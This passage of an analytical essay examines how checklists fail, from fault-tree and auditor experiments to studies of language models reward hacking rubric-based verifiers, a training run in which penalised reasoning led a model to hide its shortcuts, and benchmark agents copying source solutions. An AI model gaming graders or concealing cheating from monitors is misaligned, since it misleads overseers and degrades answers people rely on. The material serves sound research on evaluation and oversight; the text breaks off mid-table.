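In an experiment published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people suspect that a list of causes is incomplete. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. The failure was a car that won't start, delaying a trip by at least a minute. One group of students saw a tree with six named causes, and two other groups saw trees with only three. Every tree also had a branch for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named causes probably didn't cover everything. The students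 estimated how many of every 100 delays came from each branch.

If the students with the shorter trees had allowed for what was missing, they would have moved all of those delays into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the average answers:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
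| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
| Ignition | 14% | – | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | – |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| Correct figure for "all other problems", judging by the full tree | 8% | 47% | 61% |

The students attributed most of the delays from the omitted causes to the causes still listed. In a further study, people who saw a shorter tree also judged starting failures of every kind to be less likely. A checklist that leaves out half the problems may therefore make the whole system look safer, even to readers who know that no list is complete.

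Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and attributed 6% of delays to other problems. Another 16 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. This group should have attributed 44% to other problems, but attributed only 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment and students with the same tree made about 16%, though the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

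How a checklist divides its subject also affects which risks seem important. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report in *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) that splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. If a checklist has ten items on documentation and one on the stop command, readers may well conclude that documentation is the larger risk, even if nobody calculates a score.

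### Auditors with a list of warning signs

Financial auditors have long used checklists of the warning signs of fraud. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud, taken from an enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower, and so less accurately, than auditors without one.

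Asare and Wright also gave some of the auditors a standard programme of audit procedures to plan from. Their plans were less effective at detecting fraud than the other auditors' plans, judged against a benchmark that an expert panel had validated. They were also no more willing than the others to consult a fraud specialist.

An experiment that uses only a fraudulent company can't show whether a checklist makes auditors worse at spotting fraud or just makes them rate every company's fraud risk lower. An earlier experiment by Pincus (1989) used both a fraudulent company and an honest one. A questionnaire about warning signs lowered the fraud risk ratings of the fraudulent company but made no significant difference to those of the honest one, so the two companies were harder to tell apart.

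One possible explanation is *dilution*, in which irrelevant facts weaken the effect of relevant ones. Wood's *Impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* suggests that a list of warning signs encourages auditors to compare a company with a typical fraud. A fact that doesn't match, such as the company cancelling one of its 11 holidays, then seems reassuring even though it has nothing to do with fraud.

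Wood tested this on 140 auditors from four large firms, who had a little over three years' experience on average. They read about an invented publisher of college textbooks and rated the risk of fraud from 0 to 9. In the higher-risk version, managers' pay depended on ambitious sales goals and four of the seven board members came from one family. In the lower-risk version, managers had fixed salaries and most of the board came from outside the company. Half of the auditors or so also read six irrelevant facts, and about half completed a checklist of 19 warning signs. The average ratings were:

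| Company and method | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, with checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 |
| Higher risk, no checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 |
| Lower risk, with checklist | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Lower risk, no checklist | 5.61 | 5.37 |

Across both companies, the irrelevant facts lowered ratings by 0.63 points among auditors with the checklist and raised them by 0.15 among those without it. Wood concludes that the checklist made dilution worse, but the evidence is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.040 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.08. For the lower-risk company alone, the difference was not significant. For the higher-risk company, about half of the difference arose because auditors without the checklist gave higher ratings after reading the irrelevant facts, which dilution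 doesn't explain.

The same averages also suggest that the checklist had a benefit. When auditors had only relevant facts, those with the checklist rated the higher-risk company 1.42 points above the lower-risk one, while those without it rated it 0.46 points above. With irrelevant facts added, the gaps were 1.68 and 1.23. Wood didn't test these gaps, and each average comes from only 15 to 20 auditors. But the checklist's items on control by a small group and on aggressive sales goals were close to the differences between the two companies. The checklist may have helped auditors with the warning signs it listed while also making the auditors easier to distract.

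Assessing a subject one part at a time can hide problems. In *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis gave auditors a case based on a company that had experienced fraud. Auditors who had to document the strengths and weaknesses of each component of the company's controls were worse at identifying weak controls than auditors who wrote about the controls as a whole. This is probably because even troubled companies have more strengths than weaknesses, so a component-by-component record contains mostly good points, which make the few bad ones seem less important. Reviewers with experience of fraud assessments corrected for this better than other reviewers.

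### Two teams, two lists

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined how well experts could write a list of failures, whereas the experiments described so far gave people one. In 2009, two teams at large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into similar steps, which matched what a researcher saw on the wards. Each team identified 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

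The two teams' lists contained 83 different failures between them. Shebl and colleagues compared these with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two involved prescribing the drug by the wrong route and seven involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Perhaps when a team goes through the steps asking how each could go wrong, it is easy to forget that a step may not happen.

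The teams' ratings were not much better. They expected most of the failures at least once a month, but the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Incident reports are incomplete, and 22 incidents is a small sample. Even so, comparing a list with incidents its writers didn't use is one of the most direct tests of coverage, and about 41% of these incidents were of types missing from both lists.

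### Estimating how much is missing

The overlap between two lists can also be used when there are no incidents to compare them with. Suppose two assessors search the same system separately. One finds 12 failure modes, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second assessor found six of the first assessor's 12, or half. If that assessor finds about half of all failure modes, the 10 must be about half of the total:

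estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different failure modes (12 + 10 − 6) out of an estimated 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6), so about four are still missing. Ecologists call this method *capture-recapture*. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then estimate the population size from the share of marked fish in the next catch.

The calculation assumes that the assessors are independent, so that a failure mode on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Shared training breaks this assumption, because assessors who took the same course tend to find the failures it taught and miss the ones it left out. Their lists then overlap more, which makes the estimated total too low and the search look more complete than it was.

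The same thing happens if some failures are more obvious than others. Suppose a system has 40 failure modes, eight of which are so obvious that everyone finds them. One assessor finds these eight and four others, and the second finds the same eight and a different two. Their totals are still 12 and 10, but now they have eight in common, so the estimate is 15. Together the assessors have found 14, so they would conclude that only one is missing, when 26 are.

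Many real teams are far from independent. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, ran two FMEA teams in a hospital pharmacy in Sri Lanka. The same researcher guided every meeting of both teams, and all the members had attended the same medication safety workshop five months earlier. This shared preparation was sensible, but it makes agreement between the teams weak evidence that they found most of the failures.

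For the English antibiotic teams, the formula gives about 147 failures, with 64 missing from both lists. The margin of error from chance alone is roughly 40 either way. The teams worked in different hospitals and may have described the same failure in different words, both of which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Shared habits across the trust would make it too low. The estimate is too rough to use as a count, but it is a good reason not to treat the 83 failures the teams listed as complete.

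The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, approximates how likely the next observation is to be of a new kind.

chance that the next one is new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

Suppose a company has recorded 40 incidents, and six of them were of kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 40 incidents at random. In six cases out of 40, the other 39 will include no incident of the same kind.

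This estimate suits incident reports better than assessors' lists, because an assessor doesn't list the same failure twice. It assumes that incidents occur independently and that the conditions producing them stay the same. If the company gives its AI agent a new tool, past incidents predict the next one poorly. The estimate leaves out failures that nobody notices, because they never enter the records. It also doesn't measure severity, so even if new kinds of incident make up only 1% of the total, that 1% could include the worst one.

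### The alternative to a list

People without a list also forget things, so a fair test compares a checklist with whatever the assessors would otherwise do. The antibiotic teams started from their own knowledge of the process and missed the most common failure in the incident reports. A short item about omitted doses would have prevented that. The fault-tree experiment compared fuller trees with shorter ones, so its results support improving lists rather than abandoning them.

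The fraud experiments are stronger evidence against checklists because some of the auditors worked without one. But the experiments measured the auditors' overall ratings of risk, not how many warning signs they found. A checklist could easily help auditors find the signs and still harm their overall judgement. Wood suggests separating these tasks, so that a less experienced auditor fills in the checklist and a manager makes the judgement. Wood also suggests calculating the rating from the answers, but somebody would then have to choose the weights.

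An open-ended search can find some of the failures a checklist leaves out. It should probably come first, because people who have seen an incomplete list tend to overlook what is missing from it. Assessors can search separately and write down what they find before turning to the checklist. Any failures not on the list can be considered for its next version, and the overlap between the assessors' notes gives a rough idea of how many failures they have missed.

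Different methods probably miss different failures. FMEA works forward from each part or step, while a fault tree works backward from an accident, which makes combinations of causes easier to notice. Few teams seem to use both. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies; 49 used one technique and 12 used two. Most of the AI companies in SaferAI's assessment had made no commitment to open-ended search.

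Open-ended search has no natural pass mark. An empty report could mean that the system has no other serious faults, or that the assessors stopped looking too soon. To help judge which is more likely, a company can plant faults in a test copy of the system before the search begins. If the assessors find only two of ten planted faults, their failure to find real ones is weak evidence that there are none. Finding all ten would make that evidence stronger, although the assessors may still miss kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

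## What happens when the score becomes a target?

A failure that is missing from a checklist may be rare at first, but it can become common once somebody benefits from a high score, because effort shifts to the items on the list and away from everything else. The score then becomes a worse measure, even if the wording of the list stays the same and assessors apply it just as carefully.

### Goodhart's law

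In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities, such as those economists had found between the money supply and other parts of the economy, tend to collapse when a government tries to use them for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in 1979. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors for raising children's test scores. A contractor taught the children answers to questions from the test. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

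Strathern's version is a little too strong, because people who work towards a target often improve the real thing as well, at least for a while. It helps to know how the measure goes wrong. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and all four can affect a checklist:

- *Regressional.* A score is partly quality and partly luck, so choosing the top scorer also selects for luck. If quality and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores, a system that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average.
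- *Extremal.* A relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones. Medical answers that mention more relevant facts tend to be better, until an answer mentions so many that the patient can't find the advice to call an ambulance.
- *Causal.* Two things go together, but changing one does not change the other. Companies with detailed drill records may respond well to emergencies because they hold a lot of drills. Making a company write longer records won't train its staff.
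- *Adversarial.* Somebody who wants the tick uses what they know about the list. If the drill for the payment agent always uses a round sum, the software's supplier can make the screen highlight round sums.

Only the adversarial mechanism depends on someone trying to beat the list. The mechanisms also need different remedies. Retesting the top scorer on new items corrects for luck, but it doesn't help when a company has learned to write long drill records.

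### Training a model on a checklist

These effects are hard to study in companies because nobody can run the same company twice, with and without the checklist. Researchers can do almost exactly that with language models. Developers often train models on questions that have no single correct answer, using a rubric written for each question. The model writes several answers, and a second model, the *verifier*, scores each one against the rubric. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring ones. Researchers still have the original model, so they can ask judges who have never seen the rubric to compare its answers with the trained model's.

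Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for medical and science questions. The reward for an answer was:

reward = (weight of desirable items met + weight of undesirable items avoided) / total weight of all items

This is a weighted sum, so easy items can make up for an important one.

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. They rated the verifiers by how often each agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of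 both. The panel took no part in the training.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that the model had just started to pass, according to the verifier. They then worked out what share of these, by weight, all three panel judges rejected:

| Subject and verifier | Share of new passes that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | rose from 39% to 65% |
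| Science, weak verifier | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong verifier | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The untrained model met only about a quarter of the medical items by weight, so even a modest number of false passes made up a large share of its passes. The 39% at the start is therefore not in itself a sign of gaming. The rise to 65% is stronger evidence of gaming, though the model may have either produced more answers that the verifier wrongly passed or had no real improvements left to make.

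Judging by the panel's scores, both seem to have happened. With the weak verifier, the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 halfway through training and then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model's score also rose at first, from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong verifier, it finished at 31.6%. Training on badly marked checklists therefore improved the model, but after a point its answers got slightly worse while the verifier's score was still rising.

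### Three ways to fool a verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a verifier passed an item and the whole panel rejected it. They used a language model to sort the cases by the verifier's mistake, and found three main kinds (the examples here are invented):

- In 36% of cases, the item had several parts and the verifier accepted only some of them. For example, an item might require a dose and a warning about side effects, and the answer gives only the dose.
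- In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer never stated. An item might require a reason for seeing a doctor, and the answer just recommends seeing one.
- In 29%, the verifier matched the topic rather than the claim. An item might require a particular fact about iron deficiency, and the answer discusses anaemia in general.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model wrote more and more answers that exploited ordinary marking errors, and it doesn't seem to have discovered any exotic trick. The developers could have found these errors before training by testing the verifier on answers with a part missing.

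### Correct marks, worse answers

Better marking did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and the version trained with the strong verifier. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

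| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid, such as false statements. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of required safety disclaimers that answers included, by weight, rose from 26% to 60%, while the share of prohibitions they obeyed fell from 59% to 53%. Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall.

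A blank answer could earn credit on many of the *GDP.xlsx* criteria. These medical rubrics had the opposite weakness, since a model could raise its score by mentioning everything. The missing items, which would penalize misleading or bloated answers, are also harder to write, because a doctor can list the facts a good answer should include but can't list every way it could go wrong.

### How far to trust these results

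The judges' instructions may have contributed to the preference for the original model. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges without the rubric to pay special attention to factual errors, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but these instructions are also criteria, and they favour the shorter answers. So the trained model did well by one set of standards and badly by another, and most patients would probably care more about the second.

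The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with human experts on about 3,200 marks in each subject. On a 0–100 measure of agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, which is within the range of agreement between human experts. The strong verifier scored 80, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. The panel rejected 15–28% of the new passes under the strong verifier, but some of those rejections may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

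Each configuration had only one training run, and the main model was small. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, about 2 and 4.5 times the size of the main model. The share of rejected passes again rose by about 25 points. These models are still small by current standards.

A separate experiment supports the second result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used a different small model, Qwen3-4B, and judged its medical answers by two sets of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage* measured how much of a detailed, question-specific rubric an answer satisfied. *Appropriateness* measured whether it met criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1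 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

The same work includes a low-effort way to detect the problem before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra relevant item, without saying anything useful about it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, which was no larger than noise, since a harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point.

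Training on a checklist doesn't always make the answers worse. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but it rose by 16 in creative and other writing, and the researchers don't know why.

### Stopping in time

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality declines, but the training score gives no warning. In all of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at or near the end. They propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model first answers some questions with the rubric in front of it. The researchers then measure how probable the same model finds those answers when it can't see the rubric:

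gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write, unprompted, the kind of answer it would write with the rubric. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training score was highest. The warning was accurate, but acting on it would have made little difference to the panel's rubric scores.

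### Leaving out items at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed 30% or 50% of the items at every training step. They scored all the answers to a question against the same reduced list, so the scores remained comparable. The idea is that a model can't rely on a trick that satisfies one item, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, if that item is often missing.

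They trained with a cheap verifier and used a stronger model to grade the answers to separate test questions. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Medical, best score | Medical, late in training | Science, best score | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 30% left out | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
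| 50% left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Randomly omitting items during training made little difference to the best score, but scores fell less afterwards. Late in training, it raised scores by at most 3 points in medicine and 7 in science across three model sizes. Stopping at the right time would have helped more, since the science model trained on all the items peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the late score of the model trained with random omission. Each configuration had only one run, and omitting 50% of the items gave the smallest model no late gain in medicine.

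The method worked better when the researchers removed similar items together. If three items all reward clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so a model that has learned to add headings usually still gets credit for them. Removing the three as a block eliminates that credit half the time. Giving extra weight to the items that best separated good answers from bad did worse than using the ordinary rubric.

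Randomly omitting checklist items doesn't add items the list lacks. Over many steps, each item still counts in proportion to its weight, so the average incentive doesn't change. Yang and colleagues suspect that omission works by adding noise, which affects answers that depend on a single item more than answers that are good in many ways.

### Items that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum. Its method, ProRubric, sorts a rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every item in it. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that fails the group whatever else the answer contains.

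Under joint scoring, a model gains almost nothing from passing scattered easy items and a lot from completing a group. Consider a group of three equally weighted items that scores only when all three hold, where the other two items hold independently with probabilities p and q. A small increase in the first item's probability then raises the expected score by 3 × p × q times as much as it would under a simple sum. That is 0.03 times as much if the other items each hold 10% of the time, and 2.43 times as much if they each hold 90% of the time.

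The researchers compared several ways of training the same model on medical questions:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers limited in length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same items in joint groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
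| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and slightly improved coverage. But asking the judge to read the whole list and give one overall mark worked just as well, and so did a version of ProRubric that allowed partial credit for a group. These results are good evidence against marking each item separately and adding up the marks, although they don't show that a strict joint rule is the best replacement.

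ProRubric also left the model well below where it started on appropriateness. It still adds the group scores together, so a model can make up for failing one group by passing another. Training the model to imitate a set of good answers instead raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about as high as ProRubric's. Imitation made the model worse elsewhere, including a loss of almost 6 points on a medical exam, but for this task good examples seem to have been more useful than any of the checklists.

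### Attacking the rubric first

Leaving out items and grouping them both use the rubric as written. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different Yang) instead tried to repair the rubric before training. One language model wrote an answer that satisfied every item but was still bad. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only the name of the city, so it accepted an answer that correctly named Paris but placed it in Asia.

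If a second model confirmed that the fault was serious, a third model revised the rubric. The revision counted only if the bad answer now failed and a reviewer found the valid items intact. This continued for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Unrepaired model-written rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for Rubric Armor. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer, so most of the gain came from better items.

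The attack had to produce a real answer. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but did not try to make them bad. A complete bad answer proves that the loophole exists, while a description may lead to a new item that penalises good answers.

Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were small. The researchers did not track whether scores and quality diverged during training, so the evidence that the method reduces gaming is indirect. The method does address missing items, which random omission cannot do. The three research groups used different models, questions and judges, so their gains can't be ranked.

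### When the penalty falls on the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

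Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

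It was one small run, and not part of the training of any released model. But an assessor using the checklist item "the model's reasoning contains no plan to cheat" would have passed the model more often as it cheated more. The item would have been useful only while nothing rewarded the model for passing it, which is why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Exploitable, but not yet exploited

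A checklist can have a serious loophole before anyone uses it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited all 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work for AI agents, and found a shortcut to a higher score in 24 of them. In 19 of those 24, the agent had access to information it should not have had or the grading process was faulty.

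Their summary says that they found "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of the tasks, but the details are less alarming. They kept three questions separate: whether a shortcut existed, whether the agent used it, and whether it raised the score. Three tasks illustrate the difference:

- One task was to search for an efficient way of sorting 16 numbers. The best known solution was public, and the agent submitted it and received full marks without doing a search.
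- Another was to write a fast program for combining two tables of data. The expected results were in a file that the agent could read, but it ignored them and wrote a real program.
- A third was to train a very small model to predict the outcome of a game. The correct answers to the test were readable, but there was no evidence that the agent had used them.

The second task would pass a checklist item on whether the agent cheated but fail one on whether it could have cheated. The possibility of cheating matters more for a benchmark that people will keep using, because a later agent may be better at finding shortcuts or under more pressure to score well.

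Agents had already used the loophole in Frontier Science, another benchmark in the audit. They gained an unfair advantage in 331 of 494 successful attempts, mostly by finding the paper a question came from and copying its solution. In a hand-labelled subset, attempts that closely matched the source averaged 0.85 out of 1, and the rest averaged 0.40.

An agent doesn't always have to be clever to get a false pass. In the WildClawBench benchmark, an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks.

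### From models to people and firms

The exact numbers from these experiments don't apply to people. The models learned by trial and error, over hundreds of steps, without seeing the rubric. A company can read the checklist on the first day and plan around it, so it may find the easy items much faster. It can also choose a lenient assessor or lobby to change the list. But people can understand what a list is for, and many care more about that than about the score. A nurse who knows why an item matters may do the work even when nobody would notice if it were skipped.

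The incentives are more likely to carry over. If a long policy document earns as much credit as a working stop command and is much easier to produce, a company under pressure will probably write the document first. Checklist writers can run a simple equivalent of the test on edited medical answers. Before using a list, they can take a real company's evidence, add useless paperwork or remove an important safeguard, and see how much the score changes.

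People should also be able to find a checklist's loopholes by attacking it before anyone uses it. A colleague can try to invent a company that passes every item and is still dangerous. The Rubric Armor results suggest that the colleague should write the company's policies and drill logs and have an assessor mark them, because a complete example shows whether the loophole is real.

Random omission is harder to apply to companies, because in training it seems to work through noise in thousands of small updates, and companies have nothing similar. An inspector who chooses items at random still has an advantage, because the company can't prepare for only a few of them. But that is a different mechanism and needs its own evidence.

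A joint rule could even backfire. If a company meets four of the five conditions for stopping its payment agent, meeting the fifth earns credit for the whole group. The company then has a strong incentive to meet that condition, but an equally strong one to fake it, so independent evidence is especially important for items in a joint group.

In all the rubric experiments, researchers could see the decline only because they had a judge that played no part in the training. Regulators and customers could do something similar, such as occasionally commissioning an open-ended inspection by people who don't work from the list. But once the results affect whether a company gets approval, it has a reason to prepare for the inspection too.

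## How can an organisation pass without reducing risk?

An organisation can pass a checklist without reducing risk by deliberately preparing for the inspection, but it can also do so unintentionally. *Symbolic compliance* means adopting the structures or documents that a rule requires without materially changing practice or risk, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

Either could happen at the company with the payment agent. A supplier that makes the screen highlight the drill's round sums is gaming the drill. Suppose instead that a compliance manager writes a careful procedure for stopping the agent, the director signs it, and every new employee gets a copy, but the night staff never practise it because the rota leaves no time. Everyone has done what their job required, and an assessor who asks for a stop procedure will see a good one, but a wrong payment is as likely to go through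 as before.

The two problems need different remedies. Penalties for false statements can deter some gaming, but neither penalties nor a search for dishonest employees would help in the second case, because everyone has told the truth.

### How the paperwork separates from the work

The classic explanation comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. It argues that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because outsiders expect them to. Doing so brings legitimacy, which helps them attract money and avoid awkward questions. But the expected structures often suit the actual work badly. Organisations cope by *decoupling*, or keeping the formal structure separate from daily work. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, and everyone assumes that others are acting in good faith.

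This explains why organisations separate the two, but not why regulators and courts accept it. Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and sociology, studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about what an employer had to do. Employers introduced written policies, equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures, often on the advice of their own personnel departments. As these measures spread, people came to see them as what compliance meant. Judges then began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers largely determined what the law required of them.

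In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often miss this problem because auditors can't check all of an organisation's work, so they check its systems for controlling the work instead. For example, an auditor might confirm that a hospital has a process for reviewing its operations without finding out whether the reviews ever change anything. Power described such audits as rituals that reassure people whether or not the process works.

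Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy law, where companies can point to privacy officers, policies and impact assessments. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI, draws on Edelman and Waldman and suggests that the same may already be happening with AI ethics roles, committees and documents.

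Their review also points to a simpler cause, a lack of time and staff. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other development. Some practitioners said they had time only for surface-level bias tests, and others feared that their reviews were becoming box-ticking. Compliance can therefore become symbolic just because a company requires reviews without paying for enough reviewers.

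Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that adding rules can reduce a company's control over its AI. If legal, ethics, security and risk teams all share responsibility, it may become unclear who can switch a system off. This is plausible, but Frimpong offers it as a theory for others to test and has no data on how often it happens.

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how people decide which rules to take seriously. It studied an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. The company was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers an organisation's processes, while the EU's AI Act sets requirements for each AI system. In November 2025, eight of the staff spent 90 minutes assessing 14 of the Act's requirements and charting them by effort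 and impact.

The developers rated automatic logging as useful because it would help them trace faults. They had been relying on customers' often incomplete descriptions of errors. Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management fell in the corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit". The developers called the benefits of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible". They already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, and thought the formal process would mainly serve auditors.

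Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with requirements that help users or themselves, and treat the rest as box-ticking. The study covers one small company, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer, and its products were not in the Act's high-risk category. It records what the developers thought of the requirements, so it can't show how carefully they would have complied under legal pressure. But developers with these views could plausibly produce an accurate risk document that nobody uses, without meaning to mislead anyone.

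### Five audits of DNA software

The clearest case of compliance falling short of its purpose comes from forensic science. Crime-scene DNA is often a mixture from several people. *Probabilistic genotyping software* compares the mixture with a suspect's DNA and gives a likelihood ratio for the claim that the suspect, rather than an unknown person, contributed to it. The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

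A laboratory must run its own tests on the software before using it on real cases. In 2020, the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats the tests as audits and asks whether following the standard achieves what its writers wanted.

They found five reports in a public repository, all on versions of STRmix: two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. Where the wording was unclear, they chose the most permissive reading. On that reading, all five audits complied. They then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and found that the audits fell short at all five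 stages they examined:

| Stage | What the standard aims for | What the reports contain |
|---|---|---|
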